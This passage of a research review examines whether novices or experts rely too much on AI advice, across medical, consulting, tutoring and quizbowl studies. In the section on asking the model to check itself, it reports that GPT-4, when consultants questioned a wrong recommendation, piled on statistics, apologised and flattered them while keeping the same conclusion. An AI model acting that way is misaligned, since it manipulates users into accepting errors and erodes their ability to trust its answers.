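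If the doctors had been unable to tell right advice from wrong, a rough estimate is that their accuracy would have fallen by only 3 or 4 points on the cases the AI got wrong. AI help raised the share of cases in which they put the correct diagnosis first by 21.5 points. Since the AI was right about 80% of the time, they corrected about 30% of their errors when it was right, and the estimate assumes they would also have given up 30% of their correct answers when it was wrong. The study might well have missed such a small drop, because each doctor saw only two or three wrong diagnoses, and only the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis gave unaided answers to compare.

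The format of the answers may also have protected the doctors. Someone who must choose between "melanoma" and "harmless" has to give up their own answer to follow an AI that disagrees. A doctor with three guesses can add the AI's suggestion and still keep their own diagnosis at the top. Many doctors seem to have done something like this, since AI help raised the share who listed the correct diagnosis anywhere in their guesses by 43.5 percentage points, twice the improvement in first guesses.

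The comparison between the public and the doctors can't show that medical training protects people from following wrong AI advice, because, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the two groups' tasks are not directly comparable. Their comparison between the doctors and 320 medical students is more useful because both groups did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

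Even so, the measured difference was modest. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjusting for other characteristics, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). There is also some uncertainty about who took part. The analysis of the doctors' accuracy includes an "under 18" age category, so at least one entry was presumably a mistake.

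### Did the weakest performers defer most?

Xu and colleagues also report that the people who deferred most to the AI had been the least accurate without it. Among members of the public, those who deferred most had scored 65.8% on their own, and the rest had scored 72.5%. If this is right, the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead.

But some of this link comes from how the researchers defined deference. A person who ignores the AI still counts as deferential if they also get wrong the two cases that the AI got wrong. This would happen about 2% of the time for someone who is right 85% of the time, about 20% for someone who is right 55% of the time, and over 70% for doctors who are right 11.5% of the time. Many of the doctors counted as deferential may simply have found the cases too hard.

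The gap among the public is also less than one photograph out of 12. Those 12 photographs make up each person's unaided score, and two of them also determine whether the person counts as deferential. Someone who recognised one of those two from the start therefore had a higher score and was less likely to be labelled deferential.

But the finding is probably at least partly real. With AI help, the deferential members of the public improved by about 9 points and the others by about 4. People who were bad at the task and ignored the AI would not have improved at all. So the deferential group does seem to include many people who followed the AI, and weaker performers quite likely followed it more, though we can't tell from the study how much more.

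### Does it help to answer first?

One popular remedy for overreliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues report in their abstract that when the AI's diagnosis was wrong, showing it first led to worse outcomes for both groups. They recommend that doctors make their own diagnosis first.

The detailed results are weaker than this. Final accuracy was about the same whether or not the AI's diagnosis came first, for both the public and the doctors. When it came first, the deferential share was about 8 points higher among the public, but this difference was not statistically significant. Among doctors who read LLM explanations, the share was 19 points higher, but the adjusted analysis again found no significant difference.

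People who answered first could see the AI's diagnosis when they made their final decision, but people who saw it first could not. Any difference between the two conditions might be due to this and not to the order. Answering first may still be sensible, since it gives people something to compare the AI's answer with. It would probably help novices less than experts, though, because a novice's first answer is often a guess.

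### Evidence that experience makes little difference

Other studies suggest that experience is a poor predictor of how people respond to AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues found that years of experience did not reliably predict how AI help affected a radiologist's performance.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) describes a similar result for skin cancer specialists. Adding explanations to the AI's predictions improved their accuracy, but the improvement had almost no correlation with their self-reported experience (−0.08, among 61 dermatologists). However, the study tested how much explanations help on average, not whether people accept wrong advice.

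LLMs can also mislead trained doctors. Sánchez discusses a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still made mistakes after receiving wrong advice from a model. All the participants were physicians, so the trial doesn't show whether lay people would have done worse. Sánchez also cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large the effects are.

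### Reconciling the results

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of AI help on performance, which combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. The trainees in the aneurysm experiment followed more false alarms than the specialists, but they also found many more real aneurysms. If less experienced people gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice, experience could be only weakly related to the overall effect but strongly related to how well people resist errors.

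Years of practice are also a poor measure of skill. A radiologist can spend 20 years reading chest X-rays and see few brain scans. In the skin-disease study, deference did not fall steadily with years of experience. Compared with people who had one to three years of experience, those with 10 to 20 years were less deferential, but those with more than 20 were not clearly different. Doctors and students who said they knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential, slightly more than the difference between doctors and students. People who did better on a few short reasoning puzzles were also less deferential.

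The range of experience in a study also matters. The aneurysm study compared certified specialists with people who had spent six months to a year in brain imaging. A study of only qualified radiologists leaves out people who are still learning the basics, and most of the protective effect of training may come early. If so, another ten years of experience would add little. This would also support the claim about novices, because a lay person and a doctor differ more in training than two doctors do. None of these experiments compares lay people with doctors on the same task.

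Differences in the advice probably explain some of the rest. The mammogram experiment used simulated AI suggestions, and invented errors may be harder or easier to spot than a real system's. A real model's mistakes may fall on cases that people find hard or easy. In the radiography study they fell on easier ones, since both groups, before seeing any AI output, were more accurate on the X-rays that the model got wrong than on those it got right. The same doctors may seem much better at resisting wrong advice when the mistakes are obvious than when they are subtle.

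Small samples make these results harder to judge. The aneurysm study found a very large effect of experience with three people per group, while the radiography study found a modest effect that could be due to chance. Striking results from studies this small tend to be exaggerated, partly because they attract more attention. The effect of training on resistance to wrong advice is therefore more likely to resemble the modest differences between students and professionals than the aneurysm result.

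*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) treats deference as dependent on the user and the task. This fits the medical evidence better than a general division into gullible novices and sceptical experts. Neuroradiologists resisted false alarms about blood vessels that they knew well, but primary care doctors looking at photographs of rashes were rarely right to begin with, so a medical degree may not give someone much expertise in a task like that.

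## What happens in professional work when a task is just beyond the model?

The medical experiments mostly gave people one verdict at a time from a single-purpose AI system. Office workers who use a chatbot have to choose which parts of their work to hand over, and they often can't tell in advance which parts the model can do. Trained professionals also misjudge what the model can do. In the best-known experiment, management consultants with access to GPT-4 did much better than those without it on one set of tasks, and clearly worse on another task of similar apparent difficulty.

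### The 2023 consulting experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a firm that hires about 1% of its applicants. The experiment used GPT-4, which was the most capable model available at the time but is now several generations old, so the results are best read as historical evidence. The "frontier" is the limit of what a model can do, and it is "jagged" because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

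The consultants first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on writing good prompts. The consultants had reason to try hard, since the firm would report the top 20% to supervisors.

About half of them (385) worked on tasks within GPT-4's ability. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch in 18 steps, including dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts on these tasks.

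The other 373 consultants got a task that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would fail, based on the kind of case BCG uses in job interviews. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to tell the chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth. Details in the interviews changed the answer, though the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when it had all the material.

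| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (out of 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand task: coherence of the memo (out of 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the brand task, the consultants with AI finished sooner and were wrong more often. If they would otherwise have done as well as the group without AI, GPT-4 reduced the number of correct answers by about one in six, and by nearly three in ten among those who also had the training. These figures probably underestimate how often people accepted a wrong recommendation when they received one, because some consultants may never have asked GPT-4 for a recommendation. Others may have reasonably deferred to the model because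 it usually did well and they had no easy way to know that it would fail on this task.

The prompt training seems to have made the errors worse, although the difference between the two AI groups was only significant at the 10% level. On the shoe tasks, the same training slightly improved the quality of the work. We would expect both results if the training made people use the model more without helping them judge its answers, which is a good reason to distinguish skill with AI from knowledge of the subject.

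Wrong answers also scored higher when people wrote them with AI. The graders who scored the memos for coherence and persuasiveness didn't know which brand was correct. Wrong memos written without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10. AI added roughly 1.5 points, which brought a typical wrong memo close to 7, compared with just under 6 for a correct memo written without AI. The exact gap is uncertain because only about 20 people in the group without AI gave a wrong answer, but a manager who judged these memos by how persuasive they were would have favoured many of the wrong ones.

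### Did the weaker consultants lose more?

We can't learn from this experiment whether novices overrely more than experts, because all the participants were trained consultants doing consulting work. They were early in their careers, and about half had been at the firm for a year or less, so Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that more senior managers might have responded differently.

When the researchers ranked people by baseline score, the bottom half gained more from GPT-4 on the shoe tasks than the top half, though both gained a lot. The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the drop on the brand task, where the model was wrong. It reports only that consultants who had got the baseline case right were about 11 points more likely to get the main one right, and that those with a year or less at the firm were about 12 points less likely to. These figures are averages across people with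 and without AI, so they show that skill and experience helped with the case, but not whether GPT-4 hurt weaker consultants more than stronger ones.

The experiment shows that training in the relevant work isn't enough to protect people from a model's errors. Most of these consultants could solve the case alone, and access to a model they were free to ignore still made them worse at it. But only one task in the experiment was beyond the model's ability, and the researchers picked it because the model failed on it. The result shows what can happen when GPT-4 is wrong, but provides very little evidence of how often that happened in ordinary consulting work.

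### Asking the model to check itself

A follow-up examined how 244 consultants had used GPT-4 on the brand case. They were presumably the same people as in the two AI groups, which also totaled 244. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, an MIT Sloan article about the research, 60% went back and forth with the model at every stage. Another 27% handed it nearly the whole task. The remaining 14% kept control of the analysis and asked the model for specific things, and they made the most accurate recommendations.

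*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one consultant in this last group who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. At the other extreme, 44% of those who handed the task to the model submitted its output unchanged.

People may well be right to use AI selectively, but this result is weak evidence for it because the consultants chose their own way of working. Those who asked only narrow questions may have done so because they already knew how to solve the case. If so, they would have been more accurate however they used the model. There were also only about 34 of them.

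Checking the output did not reliably protect consultants from errors. Some who worked closely with GPT-4 asked it to check its own work, and its confident justifications then persuaded them of wrong answers (Fortune, 2026). Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes another analysis, of 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants working on a brand case. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept the same conclusion.

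The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the research used a 2023 model and doubts that the case has a correct answer. The second objection seems to me to have some merit, given how business cases work, but 84.5% of the consultants without AI arrived at the same recommendation, which would be surprising if the answer were a matter of taste.

 Consultants at one firm may share the same assumptions, though, so their agreement doesn't settle the matter.

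Downes is right that the model's age matters. Anthropic's testers found that Claude Mythos 5.1 readily revised its plans when a user objected, which is nearly the opposite of what GPT-4 did. If a model always defends its answers or always gives way, a user who doesn't know the answer learns little about whether the model was right by challenging it. The consultants had better evidence in the interview notes.

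### Consultants outside their field

A later BCG experiment comes closer to testing novices. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants data science problems outside their usual skills. More than 60% of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics. One group had GPT-4 and training in how to use it, while the other had training in Google searches and websites programmers commonly use. Each person got two of three tasks, which involved writing code, understanding statistics and building a predictive model. The researchers designed all three so that GPT-4 would get them wrong on its own.

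This time, among the 487 people who completed both of their tasks, those with AI scored higher than those without it, by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. On coding and statistics, the gains were largest for people with the least coding experience. AI users who could already code came within about 5 points of BCG's data scientists, who did the same tasks without AI.

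GPT-4 couldn't solve the data science tasks or the brand case alone, but it helped consultants with the former and hurt their performance on the latter. One reason is that it had much less room to lower their scores in data science. Most could solve the brand case unaided, but on the coding task those without AI scored 63 points below the data scientists. Another reason is that GPT-4 could guide people through many of the steps in the data science tasks, whereas in the brand case it gave them a finished recommendation that was wrong.

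The 49-point gain on the coding task was in the share of correct steps, and a fully correct answer required all ten. Only five people with GPT-4 got all ten right, and nobody without it did. Partial credit is a fair measure of progress, but it can make novices look closer to success than they are when a single critical failure ruins the result.

The statistics task included finding faults in an analysis plan of the kind an AI might produce. Since people with GPT-4 scored higher on the task as a whole, a model may be able to help novices criticise AI output, at least when they are told to look for mistakes. But the score also covered reading graphs and calculating probabilities, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from catching errors.

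Using GPT-4 didn't teach people much. When they later answered technical questions without it, they did no better than the other group. They had also become more overconfident about the model, rating it 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to solve each of four problems that it couldn't solve. People who had overestimated GPT-4 before the experiment still gained a lot from using it, though slightly less than others did.

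The data scientists worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't compare how novices and experts respond to the same wrong output. It does show that novices can benefit from a model that can't do the whole job.

### Small businesses in Kenya

Better performers seem to have made better use of AI advice in a field experiment in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 entrepreneurs a business assistant based on GPT-4. They found no clear average effect on revenues and profits. In a later version of the paper, they report that the assistant made businesses that had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, and may have made those that had been doing well do over 15% better.

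The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which advice they acted on. The stronger entrepreneurs appear to have been better at picking out the good suggestions.

Another possible explanation is that the same advice can be good for one business and bad for another. A shop with cash in reserve might profit from an advertising campaign that would ruin a struggling one. Low performers might have misjudged which advice suited their business, or been less able to carry it out, without being more gullible about AI in general. They were all running businesses, so they weren't novices. The estimate for high performers is also uncertain, and the researchers hedge it with "may have."

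This reverses the pattern on BCG's shoe tasks, where weaker consultants gained most. On those tasks, GPT-4's output was good enough that consultants did well by using nearly all of it. Entrepreneurs had to choose among suggestions and then deal with the results, so their judgement mattered much more.

### Experts and novices with the same AI agent

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, by Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (October 2026), is the most direct comparison of novices and experts in professional work, but also one of the smallest. Its 20 participants, all professionals at a large technology company, did the same data science task with the same AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent can carry out many steps by itself, such as writing and running code. The researchers classed eight people as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' own reports of their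 experience, confidence and how often they used the relevant skills.

The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. The instructions made clear that the data didn't record who had left, so participants needed a substitute for that information. Without guidance, the agent tended to create one from the same data it then used to make predictions. This was like labelling everyone with falling hours as "leaving" and then finding that falling hours predict who leaves. The resulting model could appear over 90% accurate while providing no information about real departures.

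Experts more often broke the problem into parts, steered the agent and examined its work. Novices more often pasted in the instructions, delegated the work and skimmed the result. Counting the people in each group shows where the differences were largest:

| | Experts (8) | Novices (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted in the task to get a plan | 3 | 6 |
| Explored the data and broke down the problem | 4 | 1 |
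| Left the implementation to the agent | 3 | 10 |
| Reviewed the output only superficially | 3 | 6 |
| Gave the agent critical guidance during review | 4 | 0 |
| Produced a full working analysis with example outputs | 2 | 6 |

Novices and experts differed more in delegation and critical review than in pasting in the task and skimming the agent's work. The same three experts pasted in the task, left the work to the agent and reviewed it superficially, so experts could work more carefully, but not all of them did.

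Novices also overestimated their own involvement. Before the task, seven of the 12 said they usually kept more control than they then did during it, and none said they usually kept less. The unfamiliar task may explain some of this gap, but the gap suggests that a novice's promise to supervise an agent closely is a weak safeguard.

Experts understood the work better, scoring 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for novices. But people who understood their work well had completed only 30% of the required material on average, compared with 76% for the rest. Two novice designers completed everything and scored zero for understanding.

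The time limit probably made this trade-off worse, because job applicants had several days for the original version of the task. With another hour, the careful experts might have finished, but the novices who had already finished would still have had to learn enough data science to check their results.

Neither group was good at catching the main error. Among those who built a model, seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts had the circular flaw in their work, and none of those 11 noticed it. Only two people in the study showed that they had recognised or avoided the problem, and both were professional data scientists. Two novices used agents to check their work, one by having agents criticise each other and the other by asking whether the work met all the requirements, but both still missed the flaw.

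With so few participants, one more careless expert could have erased the difference in error rates. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. The differences in how people worked are more convincing than the differences in the quality of their output.

### Are a stronger model's errors harder to see?

Models can do much more than they could in 2023. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, as the Center for AI Safety reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor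 Automation*.

Current models can therefore probably do many tasks that GPT-4 couldn't, and someone who learned to distrust AI from the brand case might now reject a lot of correct output. But even Claude Fable 5 fell short on most of the projects. The index also tests agents working alone, so it can't show whether a person using one would notice its failures. Its scores depend on evaluators noticing flaws in the work, which the graders of the BCG memos weren't in a position to do.

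The remaining errors will probably be harder to see. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their output, which should remove obvious mistakes faster than subtle ones. As errors become rarer, people also have less reason to look for them. When a model can do nearly all of a task, its one mistake is surrounded by competent work, like the circular model in an otherwise complete analysis.

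Ma and colleagues found some evidence that people struggle with this kind of error even when they aren't using AI. They gave participants a flawed plan and a flawed analysis to review by themselves. More than half caught most of the mistakes visible in the text, but almost nobody caught those that required checking a claim against the data. For example, none of the 20 participants noticed that the analysis found correlations close to zero and then explained what a negative correlation would mean.

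None of these experiments gave the same people the same task with both a weaker and a stronger model, so they can't establish that errors become harder to see as models improve. Some failures of strong models may still be obvious, such as code that doesn't run. Stronger models may also be better at finding mistakes, especially if a separate model does the checking. The persuasion researchers recommend this, though it failed for the novice whose agents criticised each other.

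If errors do become subtler, experts could start to miss them too, which would narrow the gap between novices and experts. The people who still catch them would probably be specialists in the exact task, like the two data scientists who saw the circularity. Experts in adjacent areas, such as PhD biologists working outside their specialty, might then be closer to novices at spotting errors than their qualifications suggest.

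## Do novices make better use of correct AI output than experts?

Novices tend to follow correct AI output more readily than experts, at least when the AI gives them one clear answer. But they also follow wrong output more readily, by about as much. They seem more willing to accept advice, which helps when the advice is usually right, but no better at judging it. Their advantage is much less certain when they have to get the right answer out of a chatbot themselves.

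### Tutors and non-tutors

In the most direct test, *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise is specific and sincere and credits the student's effort, so "good job" alone would not qualify.

Both groups completed a short training module with guidelines and examples, then judged 20 pieces of praise in each of five conditions. One condition had no AI, and the other four showed GPT-4's verdict, either alone or with a written explanation, highlighted phrases, or both. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 items. The figures below for judgments made with AI are averages across those four conditions.

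| | Trained tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Errors on items the AI got right, without AI → with AI | 25.1% → 18.1% | 22.3% → 10.8% |
| Errors on items the AI got wrong, without AI → with AI | 51.6% → 69.6% | 53.6% → 79.6% |

With AI, the non-tutors made fewer errors than the tutors when the AI was right and more when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, the non-tutors were more accurate overall. Accepting every AI verdict would have given both groups 80% accuracy, higher than either group achieved.

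The evidence for the non-tutors' advantage in accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they followed the AI more readily. Access to AI raised non-tutors' accuracy by about 4 percentage points and tutors' by about 2, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant. The paper's overall accuracy figures, 74.7% for non-tutors and 71.2% for tutors, also include the condition without AI, where non-tutors were already slightly ahead.

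A bigger problem is that the tutors were no better than the public at this task. Either their professional training didn't help them judge praise, or the short module taught everyone else enough to catch up. So the study may show how people respond to correct advice when they think of a task as part of their job, but it can't show how people with superior knowledge respond. The tutors were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39), which could account for some of the difference.

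As in the skin-disease study, written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. When tutors saw a written explanation rather than the verdict alone, their error rate fell from 20.6% to 15.6% on items the AI got right but rose from 66.0% to 75.0% on items it got wrong. The tutors may have been overruling the plain verdict partly because it came without reasons. The explanations made their answers more like those of the non-tutors, including in the mistakes they made.

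### Did either group judge the advice well?

A similar pattern appears in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026), which reanalyses public data from several experiments. In one, 244 people without art expertise made 24 judgements about art. In another, 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology made 24 judgements in their field. In both experiments, participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The AI was right in 19 of the 24 cases in each experiment.

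After correct AI advice, the dermatology professionals corrected only about 10% of their errors (relative AI reliance of 0.100), while the non-experts judging art corrected about 31% (0.306). After wrong advice, the professionals kept about 85% of their correct answers (relative self-reliance of 0.851) and the non-experts kept about 67% (0.666).

The professionals seemed better at rejecting wrong advice, and the non-experts seemed better at accepting right advice. But we can also compare how often advice fixed an error with how often it made a correct answer wrong. The tutoring figures here are rough estimates based on the net change in each group's error rate.

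| | Errors fixed by right advice | Correct answers spoiled by wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Non-tutors | 52% | 56% |
| Trained tutors | 28% | 37% |
| Non-experts judging art | 31% | 33% |
| Dermatology professionals | 10% | 15% |

All four groups gave up correct answers at least as readily as wrong ones. The experts changed their minds less often, but they don't appear to have been more selective about when they did. The dermatology professionals ignored nearly all advice and so avoided most of the harm from bad advice.

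This can still leave experts with much smaller gains when the AI is usually right. On the five cases where the AI was wrong, both groups in Liu's comparison started at about 51% accuracy. The non-experts, who judged art, then dropped by 17 points and the professionals by 7. If both groups were also right about half the time on the other 19 cases, the AI would have added about 8 points to the non-experts' accuracy across all 24 cases and only 2 to the professionals'.

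We can't attribute that gap to expertise alone, because the tasks were so different. Someone who has diagnosed skin conditions for 15 years has good reason to trust their first impression, whereas a person guessing about art has little to lose by changing their answer. Each experiment also included only five cases of wrong advice, so one unusually persuasive case could have shifted the results.

The art experiment contains another hint that people differ mainly in how readily they accept advice. Participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (correlation −0.42). If they differed mainly in judgement, we would expect the same people to do well in both cases. The corresponding relationships were weaker in dermatology.

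### Experts with a wrong answer in mind

According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Jussupow and colleagues found in 2021 that experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. They also found that novices were more easily misled by wrong advice.

Another older study, by Gaube and colleagues in 2023, reported that physicians who were not experts at reading chest X-rays benefited from correct AI advice that came with an explanation. This result is often taken as evidence for a novice advantage, but the non-experts may have gained more than specialists because they had more errors to fix.

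*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) helps explain when experts reject correct AI answers. It describes two tournaments for 23 experienced players of quizbowl, an academic trivia game. For each part of a bonus question, a team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AI agents with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

The players used the AI very well. Their initial answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Relying only on the two agents' answers, and always knowing which agent to believe, would have scored 77.6%. When teams were initially wrong and a correct AI answer was available, they failed to adopt it in 3.9% of cases. When they were initially right and an AI could have misled them, they switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of cases.

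Experts made more errors of underreliance than of overreliance, but both were rare. Most of the underreliance came from confident teams, which failed to adopt a correct AI answer 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. When players had no answer or weren't confident in it, they adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. Novices could hardly be more accepting than that, so a person's general expertise may matter less than whether they already have an answer they're confident in.

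In about half of the missed opportunities, one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer while the other had the right one. When the AIs split this way, teams missed the correct answer 64.5% of the time. These misses weren't really cases of distrusting AI either, because the teams were following one AI while overruling the other.

The same experts also relied on AI too much in another part of the game, so they weren't uniformly sceptical of it. Teams could mute an AI agent to stop it from answering quickfire questions on their behalf, where a wrong answer could lose them points. Compared with the best possible timing, 73% of muting decisions came too late and 18% too early, though teams that muted too early tended to be further off.

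It is unclear whether better quiz players made better use of AI. Gor and colleagues report in their main results that a team's skill did not predict how well it used AI. Middling teams came closest to relying on it the right amount, while one strong team relied on it too little and one weak team too much. But an appendix describes high-skill players as better calibrated than low-skill players. The study had only nine teams and no novices, so it can't resolve the question.

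### Does feeling like an expert matter more than being one?

People who merely believe they are experts also reject right answers. In the abstention experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing retirement savings. They answered, saw AI advice and could then change their answer. All the advice was good, but participants didn't know this and never learned whether their answers were right.

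Participants counted as experts if their ratings of their own financial skill were in the top 30%. Among participants whose AI gave advice on every decision, the self-rated experts switched to the AI's recommendation on 38.2% of the last two decisions, compared with 73.4% for the rest.

Some of those refusals were harmless, because each decision had two good options and the AI sometimes recommended the one the participant hadn't chosen, so final accuracy is a fairer test. The self-rated experts improved from 65% to 78%, and the others from 61% to 90%. The experts therefore fixed about 37% of their errors, and the others about 74%.

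This is some of the clearest evidence that people who don't consider themselves experts make better use of correct advice. The two groups started with similar accuracy, so the self-rated non-experts didn't gain more just because they had far more errors to fix. But the self-rated experts in this comparison made only about 38 initial errors, so the exact figures are uncertain. The AI also never gave bad advice, so nobody could lose by accepting everything, and we can't tell whether the less confident participants recognised good advice or would have followed any advice.

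The self-rated experts seem to have become less receptive to the AI's advice over time. When their initial answer was wrong, they accepted the advice 56.7% of the time early in the experiment and 41.4% later, although this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers suggest that repeatedly weighing an AI's advice against a confident opinion is tiring. In another version of the experiment, where the AI sometimes gave no advice, self-rated experts reported less mental effort and their later acceptance rate was 67.2%. A study that gives experts only one or two pieces of advice might therefore underestimate how much advice they would ignore in daily use.

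If overconfidence is the problem, teaching people to judge their own ability might help. He et al. (2023) studied this with people who overrate their skill at logical reasoning. In a reanalysis of data from 249 participants, Liu confirms that a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance to assess it more accurately, reducing their average error from 1.67 to 1.14. But the tutorial barely changed participants' final accuracy when the AI was wrong. Liu didn't test whether they became better at accepting correct advice, where we would most expect greater humility to help.

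### Three ways to lose a right answer

In all these experiments, the AI's answer appeared on the screen without any effort from the user. With a chatbot, there are three ways for someone to lose a right answer that the model could have given:

- They may never elicit it, because they leave out an important fact or ask too narrow a question.
- They may see it but fail to recognise it among other suggestions.
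- They may overrule it because they prefer their own answer.

Novices may be less likely than experts to overrule a right answer, but they could easily be worse at getting one from an AI and recognising it. The best evidence of this problem comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what conditions might be relevant and where the patient should seek care. Participants were assigned GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted.

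When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In conversations with participants, they did so 66–73% of the time, depending on the model. Participants included a relevant condition in their own answers less than 34.5% of the time.

The first drop, of about 26 points, occurred because users failed to get the right answer from the model. Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user later supplied more. But sometimes the problem was the model's output. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a dangerous bleed around the brain, and one received advice to seek emergency care while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

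The second drop is larger. Even when a relevant condition came up in the conversation, participants included one in their answers at most about half the time. The models' output contained an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. This looks more like a failure to recognise right answers than a confident refusal to accept them. But participants didn't record a diagnosis before they used the chatbot, so we can't tell how many already had one in mind and stuck with it.

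Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Participants could get credit for any relevant condition they named, but they listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so the models had more chances to include a relevant one. The scoring can't explain why people with an LLM did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. People with and without LLMs did about equally well at deciding where to seek care. The participants used models from 2024, and a current model might ask for missing details more reliably.

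Bean and colleagues' results are evidence against the general claim that novices make good use of correct AI output, but they don't show that experts would have done better, because the study had no expert group. Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an older trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using prompts that the researchers had carefully developed.

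As Sánchez points out, the trial didn't measure why the physicians lost GPT-4's advantage, so it doesn't show that they dismissed the model's correct suggestions. They may have asked poor questions or stuck to their first diagnosis. The score also gave credit for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, so a physician who wrote brief notes could have lost points without rejecting anything GPT-4 wrote.

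The trial also provides little evidence that less experienced physicians use AI better. GPT-4 added about 3 points to the scores of residents, who are still in specialist training, and half a point to those of fully qualified physicians. Neither effect was statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a modest difference between the two effects.

An invented example shows how an expert's ability to elicit right answers could outweigh a lower rate of accepting them. Suppose an expert gets a right answer from a chatbot 90% of the time and accepts 65% of those answers, while a novice gets one only 60% of the time but accepts 90% of them. The expert then uses a right answer from the chatbot in 58.5% of cases and the novice in 54%. An experiment that showed both of them the right answer would detect only the novice's higher acceptance rate.

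### How far is the claim true?

Novices are generally better than experts at accepting correct AI output when they are shown the answer, though the qualified radiographers described earlier fixed slightly more of their errors after correct advice than the students did. The claim is weakest for open-ended conversations, where novices have to know what to ask and which suggestion to take. Novices in biology trials have also scored lower than the model working alone.

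The tutoring study gives a rough idea of how much the value of this advantage depends on the AI's accuracy. If people's habits and the difficulty of the items stayed the same, an AI that was right 95% of the time would raise the non-tutors' accuracy by about 10 points and the tutors' by 6. One that was right half the time would lower the non-tutors' accuracy by about 7 points and the tutors' by 5 or 6. At an AI accuracy of about 70%, neither group's accuracy would change.

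People would probably change their habits, but perhaps not quickly enough. Liu also reanalysed a chess experiment in which one group's AI was right 80% of the time for the first 20 trials and 20% of the time after that. The share of good moves in participants' final choices fell from 69.6% shortly before the change to 20.8% in the next five trials, and recovered only to 32.8% in the five after that. Their unaided first choices showed no comparable decline. Ten trials were not enough for most of them to unlearn the habit of following the AI's advice.

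## What did novices in biology trials do with right and wrong output?

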